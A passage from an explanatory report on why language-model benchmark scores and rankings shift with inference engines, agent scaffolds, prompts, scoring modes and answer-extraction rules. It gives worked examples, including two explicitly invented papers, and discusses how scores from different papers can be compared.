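| vLLM | 78.32 | 33.84 | 90.47 |

Switching only the engine changed the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 16.60 points. The model gave different answers under Ollama and transformers on about 360 of the 1,319 questions (27%), although the number of correct answers differed by only about 220. Qwen3-4B's score varied by 0.38 points between engines.

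Pape and colleagues traced most of the large gaps to two hidden defaults. Ollama adds a beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of a text, even when the evaluator sets it to leave the prompt unchanged. The DeepSeek model's chat template already contains that token, so the prompt started with two. Removing the extra token raised the model's score by 7.35 points. Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score in Ollama had been 10 points below the reference, and the same fix raised it by 8.34 points. The score of Qwen3-4B, whose template doesn't use the token, didn't change.

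Ollama's other default is a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens less likely if they have already appeared. A common form of the penalty divides a token's logit by 1.1 when the logit is positive. Suppose a model has written "48" and needs to write it again. The logit for "48" is 10.0, and the next best token has 9.5. The penalty reduces 10.0 to 9.09, so greedy decoding picks the wrong token. Arithmetic often requires repeating numbers, so this is a poor default for GSM8K. Turning the penalty off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.67 points.

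The two gains add up to 19 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, so they probably overlap. Both faults are easy to fix once someone knows about them, so the gap mainly reflects what happens when an evaluator trusts the defaults, not an unavoidable difference between engines.

Smaller differences remain after the defaults match. Engines reuse stored results, round numbers at different stages and break ties between equally probable tokens in different ways. Turning off the reuse of stored prompt computations raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA Diamond score by 3.54 points in Ollama (seven of the 198 questions) and lowered it by 0.51 points in llama.cpp (one question). No single optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores, and large differences between engines remained after a switch from greedy decoding to sampling.

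Readers of a paper often can't tell which engine its authors used. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors ran open models themselves. Of the 2,257 papers released without code, 36% named the engine.

When an evaluator reaches an open model through a company's API, the company chooses the engine and may introduce problems. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% with the best providers and below 40% with the worst, according to The Decoder's reading of Epoch AI's chart. The failures included refused requests, empty replies and output limits lower than advertised. Amazon's service didn't receive the requested reasoning effort for gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels.

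Some of that spread comes from how Epoch AI counted errors. It retried each failed question up to three times and then marked it wrong. That suits a comparison of providers, but for its published benchmark results Epoch AI normally makes sure that no errors remain. A score below 40% for GLM-4.6 is therefore largely due to failed requests, much like the 0.3% that GPT-5.4 got on SecEval when the provider rejected its requests.

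The API used to query a model can also affect its score. MiniMax, a model developer cited by Epoch AI, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own API and the standard OpenAI-style one. MiniMax has an interest in steering users to its own API, but the gap could also arise because a standard interface may not support every feature of a model.

### Harnesses for agents

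Agent researchers use "harness" in another sense. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps using tools, such as a file editor or a web browser. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the software that decides what the model sees at each step, carries out its tool calls, checks the results and decides when to stop. Others call this software a scaffold. It helps the model produce the work that an evaluation framework then grades, so changing the scaffold can change what the model can do as well as its score.

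Changing the scaffold often has a large effect on scores. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software faults, Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, Zhang and colleagues cite scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. The six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in the standardised scaffold. Tools account for part of such effects. In *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, removing tool access cut o4-mini's score on MatSciBench from 74% to 38%.

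Zhang and colleagues argue that, among leading models on long tasks, the scaffold often matters at least as much as the model. A larger experiment, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), gives this mixed support. It tested 19 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Among the 18 models that ran in every scaffold, the median gap between the best and worst model in the same scaffold was 47.9 points, while the median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 8.3 points.

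Among the five highest-scoring models, the gap between models shrank to 7.9 points, while the gap between scaffolds was 9.6 points. GPT-6 Astra, for example, passed 65.3% of its attempts in a scaffold called Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code. The gap between the top models is narrow partly because they were selected for having similarly high scores, and the gap across all 18 is wide because some of those models are weak. The argument therefore holds narrowly for the comparison it was about.

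Averaged over the 18 models, the five scaffolds' pass rates ranged only from 42.2% to 44.7%, so a scaffold that helped one model often hurt another. The project's lead author works for the OpenClaw Foundation, but the OpenClaw scaffold ranked in the middle of the five.

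## When settings change which model ranks first

A setting can change how models rank only if it affects some models' scores more than others. If a stricter extraction rule took 5 points off every model's score, the best model would still rank first.

### When two models swap places

The score of model m under setting c is the sum of four parts:

S(m, c) = μ + α(m) + β(c) + γ(m, c)

Here μ is the average score over all models and settings. The model effect α(m) is how far model m's average score is above or below μ, and the setting effect β(c) is how far the average score under setting c is above or below μ. The interaction γ(m, c) is how much better or worse model m does under setting c than the other three terms predict.

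Subtracting model B's score from model A's gives

S(A, c) − S(B, c) = [α(A) − α(B)] + [γ(A, c) − γ(B, c)]

The setting effect is the same for both models, so it cancels out of the comparison. If A is better on average, B still ranks higher under setting c when the setting raises B's score relative to A's by more than A's average lead, that is, when γ(B, c) − γ(A, c) > α(A) − α(B).

The 2023 MMLU scores of LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B are an example. LLaMA-65B scored 63.6 under the original code and 48.8 in the LM Evaluation Harness, while Falcon-40B scored 55.8 and 52.7. Averaged over the two settings, LLaMA-65B led by 1.95 points. Switching to the harness lowered the pair's average by about 9 points, which alone would not have changed their order. But the interaction between model and setting raised Falcon-40B's harness score by about 2.9 points and lowered LLaMA-65B's by the same amount. This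 5.85-point shift was larger than LLaMA-65B's average lead, so Falcon-40B ranked first in the harness by 3.9 points.

An interaction can change the gap between two models without changing their order. For example, a setting that halves every score moves models at 80 and 60 to 40 and 30. But some of the interactions in earlier sections are large enough to reverse almost any ranking. In Verma's tests, letter scoring under a chat template lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 56 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6. Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6 swapped places on RedSage-Bench when the scoring mode changed.

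### Twelve models under 26 configurations

In 2024, Alzahrani and colleagues changed the evaluation set-up behind a public leaderboard and found that models moved several places. Parupudi (2026) asked in *There Is No Neutral Harness* how many different models an evaluator could rank first while making only reasonable choices.

The experiment ran 12 instruction-tuned open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on the same 3,679 questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA. Twenty-four of the configurations use generation scoring and combine four prompts with six orders of the answer options. The other two use likelihood scoring in the cloze format, with slightly different wording. Decoding was greedy, and the prompts contained no solved examples. This is who came first:

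| Prompt | Configurations | First place | Winner's score | Lead over second place (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options labelled A. to D. | 6 | Gemma4-31B in all 6 | 87.3–88.6 | 158–206 |
| Options labelled (A) to (D) | 6 | Gemma4-31B in all 6 | 81.5–82.5 | 187–240 |
| Options labelled 1. to 4. | 6 | Qwen3-14B in all 6 | 60.1–62.8 | 91–292 |
| Options labelled A) to D), with a longer instruction | 6 | Gemma4-31B in 4, Qwen3-14B in 2 | 74.2–75.4 | 7–27 |
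| Cloze, likelihood scoring | 2 | Llama-3.3-70B in 1, Mixtral-8x7B in 1 | 60.5–61.0 | 1–3 |

Four models reach first place, but one of them leads by only one question and another by three. Under likelihood scoring, Llama-3.3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B are effectively tied, and which one ranks first is a matter of chance. When Parupudi removed TruthfulQA from the set, Mixtral-8x7B no longer ranked first, leaving three winners. It is more surprising that Mixtral-8x7B competes for first place at all, because it ranks eleventh of 12 under the reference configuration (labels A. to D., original option order, generation scoring).

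Either Gemma4-31B or Qwen3-14B ranks first in each of the other 24 configurations. The lead is wide in 18 of these, but under the longer instruction it never exceeds 27 questions, or 0.7 points.

The strongest reversal in the grid comes from changing the labels from letters to digits. With the options in their original order, Gemma4-31B fell from 88.0 to at most 60.2, while Qwen3-14B fell from 79.9 to 62.7. Gemma4-31B therefore went from leading by 8 points to trailing by at least 2.5. The change also lowered the higher of the two models' scores by 25 points.

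A model that answers 88% of the questions correctly can probably still answer them when the labels change, so the loss of a quarter of them more likely comes from how the program reads the replies. Parupudi capped replies at 8 tokens, so a model that starts with a sentence may be cut off before it gives its label, and the program counts a reply without a label as wrong. The letter rule can also find a label where there is none, by reading the article "a" as answer A. The scores don't separate wrong answers from unreadable ones, so the reversal may show which model works better with this particular prompt, cap and extraction rule.

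Gemma4-31B also has the widest score range of any model, from 30.6 to 88.6. The low end almost certainly comes from likelihood scoring. The model fell to ninth and tenth place in the two likelihood configurations. In the original option order, it answered 41.2% of the questions correctly under all four generation prompts, so it scored at least that under each of them.

Over the whole grid, the average Kendall correlation between the reference ranking and the others is 0.42. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so switching from the reference configuration to another reverses about 29% of the pairs on average.

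### Do fragile questions decide the ranking?

Parupudi calls a question fragile for a model if the model gets it right under some of the 26 configurations and wrong under others, and stable otherwise. Parupudi compared each model with its neighbour in the reference ranking. On the questions that were stable for both models, five of the 11 pairs had identical results, four differed on a single question, and in the other two the models got different questions right but the same number in total. Fragile questions accounted for 95.7% of the gap between neighbours on average, and Parupudi concludes that the stable questions don't support the ranking.

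The percentage depends heavily on how many configurations a model must answer a question correctly under for the question to count as stable. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly under each configuration, independently of the others. It would be right under all of four configurations on 81% of the questions, but under all of 26 on only 26%. Real configurations resemble each other, so the number of stable questions falls more slowly, but adding configurations can never increase it.

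In Parupudi's data, the ten model pairs with a gap had an average of 154 questions that were stable for both models, or 4.2% of the 3,679 questions. The other 95.8% were fragile for at least one of the two. If the gap were spread evenly over all the questions, the fragile ones would account for about 95.8% of it, which is almost exactly what Parupudi found.

The average also gives a pair separated by three questions the same weight as a pair separated by 300. When Parupudi pooled the questions instead, the fragile share rose to 99.7%, so stable questions do make up a smaller share of the gap than of the benchmark. But a stable question can separate two models only if one answers it correctly under all 26 configurations and the other never does. Two models of similar strength will rarely differ that much on a question, even if one is better.

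Parupudi considered whether fragile questions are simply the hard ones, which would make it reasonable for them to decide the ranking. Part of the answer is that questions a model always gets wrong count as stable. Parupudi also found a modest correlation (0.28) between how fragile a question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones.

Settings also affect rankings on shortened benchmarks, which keep only the questions that separate models best. The 100 most discriminating questions were fragile for 96% of the models on average, compared with 85% for the full set. On the full set, four models reached first place under some configuration. The average was 5.7 models on the 100 most discriminating questions and 5.1 on 100 random questions, so most of the increase comes from having fewer questions.

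### Scoring mode, prompt format and option order

To compare the settings with each other, Parupudi varied one at a time from the reference and counted the questions that a model got right under every variant. A lower number means that the setting disturbs more correct answers. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | All six option orders | All four generation prompts | Generation and both likelihood prompts |
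|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 80.3 | 41.2 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.9 | 44.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.2 | 52.9 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.4 | 31.6 | 26.9 |
| Average of 12 models | 59.8 | 39.6 | 31.4 |

The scoring mode is the most disruptive setting for nine of the 12 models, even though it had the fewest chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one. It has only three variants, compared with four prompts and six option orders. As Parupudi points out, this strengthens the result.

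But the two likelihood configurations change more than the scoring mode. They also remove the options from the prompt and divide each option's log-probability by its number of tokens. Removing the options can have a large effect by itself, such as the 25-point drop that Gu and colleagues measured for Llama3-70B on ARC-Challenge. When Verma used prompts with solved examples, the two scoring modes were only 0.6 points apart for Qwen3-14B. Switching from a lettered prompt with generation to a cloze prompt with likelihoods therefore greatly changed Parupudi's results, but we can't tell how much of the change came from the scoring mode.

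Option order changes a strong model's score only slightly, but it changes which questions the model gets right. With labels A. to D., Gemma4-31B scored between 87.3 and 88.6 in each of the six orders, but it answered only 80.3% of the questions correctly in all six. Weak models depend more on the order. Llama-3.2-3B scored 54.7 under the reference configuration and answered 29.4% of the questions correctly in all six orders. In Parupudi's version of TruthfulQA, the correct option always comes first in the original order. Llama-3.2-3B scored 19 points higher with that order than with one that puts the correct option last.

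The grid contains no solved examples, which add another choice. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders and scored it on the same 1,000 MMLU questions each time:

| Order of the examples | Score |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 35.8 |
| 3, 4, 0, 1, 2 | 51.0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 4, 0 | 48.0 |
| 4, 1, 3, 0, 2 | 69.8 |
| 4, 2, 3, 0, 1 | 68.9 |

The examples' original order in the source gave the lowest score, 34 points below the best. Both high scores came from orders that start with example 4, but five orders are too few to tell whether that is the reason. The test included only Qwen3-8B, so it doesn't show a change in ranking, but a model that scored 60% under every order would beat Qwen3-8B under three of these orders and lose to it under the other two.

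### Reversals among three similar models

Parupudi's models differ greatly in size, whereas Li and colleagues tested three of similar size: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Yi-1.5-9B-Chat. They used five benchmarks on truthfulness, social bias, hate speech and needless refusals, and varied the prompt template, the decoding method, the number of solved examples and the scoring mode. In total, they tested 612 combinations of model, benchmark and configuration. They compressed all model weights to four bits, as someone with a single consumer graphics card might.

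For each pair of models, they counted the configurations in which each model was ahead, took the smaller count and divided it by the number of configurations. The resulting reversal rate is 0 if the same model is never behind, and it can't exceed 50%. The table gives the highest rate among the three pairs, in per cent:

| Benchmark | All 48 configurations | Generation only (36) | Likelihood only (12) |
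|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9 | 36.1 | 0.0 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 43.8 | 25.0 | 8.3 |
| ToxiGen (hate speech) | 35.4 | 36.1 | 41.7 |
| XSTest (needless refusals) | 29.2 | 36.1 | 16.7 |

CrowS-Pairs, another benchmark on social bias, allows only likelihood scoring and had a rate of 25.0% over 12 configurations.

On TruthfulQA, the three models kept the same order in all 12 likelihood configurations, so part of the 47.9% comes from mixing two scoring modes that measure different things. But one pair still reversed in 13 of the 36 generation configurations. On ToxiGen and XSTest, reversals were at least as frequent within generation scoring as in the full set, so keeping to one scoring mode wouldn't have stabilised the ranking.

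On XSTest, all six possible rankings of the three models occurred under some configuration. One ranking appeared only with sampling at a temperature of 0.7. The other five still occurred when Li and colleagues included only the most conventional settings.

These rates are high partly because the models' average scores are so close. On ToxiGen, the averages differ by at most 5.4 points (75.7 to 81.1), while each model's score varied by 35 to 38 points between configurations. Even a small interaction between model and configuration can reverse a lead of a few points. The reversal rate also counts a lead of one question the same as a lead of fifty, so it measures how often the order changed, not whether the change would matter to someone choosing a model.

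Li and colleagues also split the variation in the generation scores into the parts from the formula above. Interactions made up 41% to 54% of the variation, depending on the benchmark. Some of these are between two settings, such as the prompt template and the decoding method, and shift all models' scores together. The share that can reorder models is therefore smaller than these percentages.

### Ranks before and after standardisation

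The experiments so far compare settings that someone could defend. The cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues compares the benchmarks as released with the same benchmarks under one standardised harness. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the old and new rankings, which is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

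| Benchmark | Questions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | 100 | −0.47 |
| SecEval | 2,189 | 0.03 |
| AthenaBench | 8,100 | 0.42 |
| SecBench | 661 | 0.50 |
| CTI-Bench | 4,610 | 0.64 |
| SECURE | 2,502 | 0.65 |
| RedSage-Bench | 30,000 | 0.71 |
| CyberMetric | 500 | 0.73 |

On MMLU-CS, the top three models under the original procedure were all cybersecurity specialists. After standardisation, the top five were all general models, and Primus-Nemotron dropped from first place to eighth. If the new ranking is right, someone choosing a specialist model based on the original ranking would have been misled.

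The evidence is also weakest for MMLU-CS, which has only 100 questions, so the uncertainty in a score is as large as ±7.5 points. Berriche and colleagues checked for noise by drawing the questions at random 5,000 times and recomputing the standardised ranking each time. Every shift of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the draws. But they compared each draw with the same fixed original ranking, so the check leaves out the noise in the original scores. This makes little difference for RedSage-Bench, which has 30,000 questions, but it could matter for MMLU-CS. The drop of seven places is probably real, but a drop of three might be noise.

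Many of the shifts in rank come from correcting faulty results. Gemma-4 rose by three to seven places on all eight benchmarks, largely because much of its original output was unreadable. Its SecBench score went from 33.9 to 86.7. The count of nine models leaves out the most extreme correction, which was GPT-5.4 on SecEval. Its original score of 0.3%, caused by rejected requests, would have put it last, and its standardised score put it first. The published shift is zero, which fits only if the original ranking used the 81.4% from the run with a higher output limit.

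Berriche and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that published rankings can be badly wrong, but weaker evidence about how much rankings would differ between two sound configurations. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept their places on six of the eight benchmarks, apparently because the original programs rarely misread their replies.

In the same study, changing the prompts and inference settings reordered the models more than changing the answer-extraction method did on five of the eight benchmarks. On AthenaBench, the rank correlation was 0.34 when only the generated answers changed and 0.99 when only the extraction method changed. An evaluator who only re-scored stored outputs with a better extraction method would have missed most of that reordering.

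### When rankings hold

Rewording the questions seems to leave rankings mostly unchanged. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, then tested 34 models on them. On MMLU, 28 of the models did worse on the paraphrases, five stayed about the same and one improved. But Kendall's tau between the rankings on the original and paraphrased questions was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so fewer than one in twenty pairs of models changed order. In the formula's terms, paraphrasing has a clear setting effect and a small interaction.

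Individual answers were much less steady. On average, a model gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of the questions across the original wording and its paraphrases.

The study's design makes a high correlation easier to reach. The models' average scores range from 24% to 87%, so most pairs are too far apart for a small interaction to reverse their order. The ranking on paraphrases uses each model's median over 1,000 random mixtures of wordings, which evens out the effect of any one wording. Lunardi and colleagues also kept the option order, the instruction and the scoring rule fixed, and these settings caused the largest reversals elsewhere.

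Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, also found that prompts mattered less than expected. They analysed 15 models' answers to MMLU under 100 prompt variants and calculated how far each model's rank could plausibly vary. When they treated the prompts as the source of uncertainty, nearly every model had a clear rank. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample from a larger set of possible subjects, the ranges overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. These ranges are for scores averaged over the 100 prompts. A published score usually comes from one prompt, so a rank based on it is less certain.

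A German benchmark for the public sector, *MÖVE* (2026), tested 15 models with three prompts each. A typical model's overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied by 0.034 between prompts, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. Models in the middle of the table often swapped places because a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move one by several ranks. The strongest and weakest groups stayed apart under all three prompts. A reader can therefore trust a lead several times larger than the effect of the settings, provided every model's output was readable.

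Adding more questions to a benchmark doesn't make close rankings safe from interactions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked this out for agents, where the scaffold acts as the setting. They measure the reliability of a ranking on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the differences between models would carry over fully to other tasks and scaffolds. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability is

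V(model) / [V(model) + V(interaction) / n]

where V(model) is the variance of the model effects, V(interaction) is the variance of the interactions between model and scaffold, and n is the number of scaffolds tested. If these variances are 4 and 2, one scaffold gives at most 4 / 6, or 0.67, however many tasks the models attempt. Four scaffolds give 4 / 4.5, or 0.89.

In data from 22 agent benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of complete systems, each a model with a fixed scaffold, were very reliable, with reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994. Rankings of the models themselves had reliabilities of 0.148 to 0.841, and unlimited extra tasks would have raised these by at most 0.097.

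The same arithmetic applies to prompts and option orders, so testing models on fewer questions under several configurations can give a better ranking than testing them on many questions under one. But averaging only makes sense over configurations that work for every model. A stop sequence that empties one model's replies needs fixing, because including it in the average would still lower that model's rank.

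## When scores from different papers can be compared

Two papers seldom use the same configuration. A reader can't simply trust one paper and discount the other, because evaluators disagree about which configuration, if any, is right. They hold roughly four positions.

### One standard for every model

Some evaluators want every model tested with the same prompt, output length limit, answer-extraction rule and metric, the way public leaderboards do it. Any difference in scores must then come from the models or from noise, and anyone can check whether a paper followed the standard.

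Somebody has to choose the standard. For the defaults in the LM Evaluation Harness, Biderman and colleagues use an order of priority:

1. the procedure that people who train language models agree on
2. a clear official implementation
3. the procedure that people who evaluate models agree on
4. their own preference among the common implementations, with priority for those in papers about training models

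Biderman and colleagues put model trainers first for mostly practical reasons. Trainers are harder to persuade than evaluators, and many never release their models in the form they tested, so others have to copy their set-up to get comparable scores. Trainers also see strong models first and tend to know how to test them. The drawback is that companies can shape the tests of their own products, and Biderman and colleagues themselves describe evaluations as advertisements.

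A more serious objection is that identical settings can suit one model and greatly lower another's score. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy in the cloze format and 26.5%, about chance, when it had to answer by letter. Biderman and colleagues suggest that if answering by letter had become the standard early on, researchers could easily have concluded that the model's training data was worthless, when the model had only failed to learn a format.

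People can also tune models to a fixed evaluation standard. Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to match the format of Hugging Face's leaderboard, including the separator tokens in particular versions of the harness.

### Each model at its best

Another view is that a benchmark should measure what a model can do, so a score below the model's best understates its ability. Gu and colleagues apply this view when they keep the higher of a base model's letter and cloze scores. For agents, Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to assess the frontier of ability and a standard scaffold to compare models.

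Customising the set-up for each model can make a comparison unfair if some models get more effort than others. A company may spend weeks on prompts for its own model and an hour on a competitor's. Epoch AI warns that this customising can also turn into optimising for the test. Biderman and colleagues advise against tuning prompts for a particular model and want researchers to disclose how much prompt engineering they did.

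Picking the best of several scores also inflates the result. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% under each of ten prompts. On 1,319 questions, chance gives each score a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten scores would average 91.3%. In practice, every prompt is tested on the same questions, so the errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. To avoid it, an evaluator can give every model the same list of prompts, choose each model's prompt on one set of questions, and report its score on another.

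### Settings close to real use

Someone choosing a model mainly wants to know how it will perform in their own application. Biderman and colleagues consider generation scoring closer to actual use than likelihood scoring, because chatbot users see text, not probabilities.

Realistic settings give several standards instead of one, because different applications need different tests. One user reads long replies in a chat window, another pays for each token and caps replies at 512 tokens, and a third passes the output straight to a program. Some benchmarks resemble school exams more than anything people ask a chatbot, and realistic settings can't make their questions realistic. Commercial products also change often, so their scores are hard to reproduce.

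### A range of settings

The last position is that several configurations are defensible and evaluators should report the scores under all of them. Parupudi argues that a model's accuracy is a range, and that the single number on a leaderboard is one point within it. Most papers from BigScience, a collaborative research project on language models, reported how scores were distributed across prompts. The LM Evaluation Harness now includes tools for doing this.

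The range of scores depends on which configurations the evaluator includes. In Parupudi's 26-configuration grid, Gemma4-31B ranks first of 12 models by its best score and ninth by its worst. A very low worst score may also come from an extraction rule that fails to parse the model's replies, which is a fault to fix rather than a form of uncertainty.

Reporting each model's range of scores separately can also hide a consistent lead. If model A scores 60, 70 and 80 under three configurations and model B scores 55, 65 and 75, their ranges overlap from 60 to 75, but A leads by 5 points every time. It is better to report the difference between the models under each configuration.

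The best evaluation settings depend on the claim. To rank models, an evaluator should use the same few configurations for all of them, after checking that the scorer can read every model's replies. To show the most a model can do, an evaluator can tune the settings, provided the paper reports how much tuning was done. A company choosing a model should test the candidates under the company's own limits.

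Berriche and colleagues list four evaluation choices with reasonable alternatives: how to extract answers, whether to count invalid responses in the denominator, whether to give related answers partial credit, and whether to score by likelihood or generation. In their audit, each of these choices moved some score by at least 30 points. They don't present their standardised harness as the only correct evaluator.

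### Whether the answer format counts

The four positions also differ on badly formatted answers. Counting them as wrong makes sense for someone whose software needs an exact format, but only if the prompt clearly asked for that format. CyberMetric's prompt showed the required format with a literal placeholder, "ANSWER: X". Gemma-4 copied the placeholder, and two other models returned mostly empty replies. One of those, Foundation-Sec, scored 1.0%, while the median of the unaffected models was 91.9%. Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder, and all the affected models gave valid answers again. Counting the original replies as wrong would penalize the models for a flaw in the prompt.

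Failure to follow the required answer format should lower a benchmark's main score only if the benchmark is meant to test format, and otherwise format should be scored separately. Readers often can't separate the two themselves because, as Biderman and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell a wrong answer from a correct one in the wrong format without the extraction code or the model's outputs.

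### Two invented papers

Suppose paper A reports that a model called Alder scores 90.0% on GSM8K, and paper B reports 92.5% for a model called Birch. A careful reader finds these settings:

| Check | Paper A (Alder, 90.0%) | Paper B (Birch, 92.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring mode | Generation | Generation |
| Prompt and examples | Eight solved examples, no chat template | No examples, chat template |
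| Cap and stop sequences | 256 tokens, stops at "Question:" | Not stated |
| Extraction rule | Number after four hash signs | Not stated |
| Metric and denominator | Exact match, all 1,319 questions | "Accuracy" |
| Framework | LM Evaluation Harness 0.4.5 | Internal framework |

The scoring modes match, as they must on GSM8K, which has no answer options to compare. If they differed on MMLU, the scores couldn't be compared, because the reader can't correct for the difference.

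The prompts differ, and the reader can't tell which model this helped. Biderman and colleagues found that the better prompt style varies by model.

Paper A's cap of 256 tokens may have cut off some of Alder's replies. If the paper gives a truncation rate, the reader can calculate the most the cap could have lowered the score. For example, if 4% of replies were truncated, a higher cap could add at most 4 points, and it would add all 4 only if every truncated reply was marked wrong but would have reached the right answer. Without the rate, the reader knows only that a higher cap could add at most 10 points, because Alder scored 90%.

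The extraction rule could explain the whole 2.5-point gap between Alder and Birch. When Verma scored one set of Qwen3-8B replies under two rules, the hash-sign rule gave a score 2.5 points lower than the last-number rule.

Paper B's "accuracy" may leave out invalid responses. If 40 of Birch's 1,319 replies had no readable answer, 1,183 correct answers out of the remaining 1,279 would give 92.5%. Dividing by all 1,319 questions would give 89.7%, which would put Birch behind Alder.

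An evaluation can also leave out some of a benchmark's questions. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure issues. A score of 70% on 477 problems would be 66.8% if the 23 missing ones counted as failures.

Two papers can even use the same name for different metrics. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, give an example with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text (lower is better). The formula is

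perplexity = e^(L / N)

where L is the total negative log-probability of the text and N is its length. One common script counts N in tokens, while the LM Evaluation Harness can count it in words. With the same L, Llama-2-7B gets 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. OPT-6.7B gets 10.86 and 12.29. Llama-2-7B's word-level figure is still below OPT-6.7B's token-level one, but the gap shrinks from 5.4 to 2.1 if a reader mixes the two.

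The software listed in the last row of the table determines who can repeat each test. If Birch is available, anyone can download version 0.4.5 of the harness and run Birch through it, but only paper B's team can run Alder through the team's internal framework.

The low cap and the hash-sign rule probably lowered Alder's score, and leaving out invalid responses would have raised Birch's. All three settings would exaggerate Birch's lead, so the reader has no good reason to rank Birch first. The reader can still infer that both models solve most grade-school word problems. A model rarely gets the right number by accident, so a high GSM8K score is good evidence of ability as long as the denominator includes all the questions. A low score is much weaker evidence that a model can't solve the problems, because many settings can cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

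### Sampling error and the effects of settings

Paper A might print its score as 90.0 ± 1.6. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side. With p = 0.9 and n = 1,319, the standard error is 0.83 points, which gives the 1.6. The interval describes how much the score might change with a different sample of similar questions. The LM Evaluation Harness reports a standard error of this kind by default.

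If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference between them has a margin of about 2.2 points. Birch's lead of 2.5 is slightly larger, so a reader who relied on error bars alone would conclude that Birch is better. But error bars don't include the effects of settings. Here they are side by side for GSM8K, using Verma's results for Qwen3-8B and the comparison of inference engines by Pape and colleagues:

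| What changes | Effect on the score (points) |
|---|---|
| A new sample of 1,319 similar questions, at 90% | ±1.6 |
| The same sweep repeated | 0.1 |
| Hash-sign rule or last-number rule | 2.5 |
| Inference engine, for one small reasoning model | up to 16.6 |
| Loose phrase rule or last-number rule | 35.8 |
| Cap of 256 or 512 tokens | 40.5 |

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces only the sampling error. Suppose that error has a standard deviation of 0.83 points, and the choice among reasonable settings adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The combined standard deviation is √(0.83² + 3²), or about 3.1 points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±6.1 points. With a hundred times as many questions, the margin would still be about ±5.9 points.

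Sampling error is larger on small benchmarks. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, has a margin of error of ±4.6 points at a score of 90%. Biderman and colleagues show two plots of GPQA scores for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, one with a single run per model and one with 95% intervals from ten runs. The two plots lead to very different conclusions about which models are better.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined 227 papers that use a language model as judge to compare systems. Fewer than half reported any uncertainty, and only about a fifth reported replication.

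### Re-running the other model

Biderman and colleagues advise researchers not to copy scores from other papers unless they can verify that the same code produced them. If researchers must copy scores, they should clearly mark them. In the invented example, paper B's team would run Alder through its own framework and report that result beside Birch's.

Most developers don't re-run the models they compare against under one set-up. In a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, Türkoğlu (2026, *The novelty exposed*) found that only eight did, while 22 took some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Eight included a third-party evaluation. Two language-model coders classified the reports and agreed well on these items. A script confirmed that the passages they quoted exist, but no person has checked their work.

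Sometimes a team has no choice. Meta's first LLaMA paper copied scores for the models PaLM and Chinchilla because neither was publicly available.

Re-running competitors' models also has a problem, since a team has little incentive to find the settings under which they score well. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers on improving reasoning through reinforcement learning. The replicators found no improvement. The papers had shown gains because they gave the original models much lower scores than earlier work had reported. In another field, 76 papers claimed that machine learning solved certain equations faster than numerical methods, and 60 of them under-reported the numerical methods' results.

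A team can guard against this by comparing its re-run score with the competitor's published score. If the re-run score is several points lower, the team should find out why before reporting it. Hugging Face found the faults in its MATH scoring after noticing such a gap for Qwen models.

Developers' own figures aren't always unreliable. According to Epoch AI, the GPQA Diamond scores that developers publish match independent runs.

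### What the documentation leaves out

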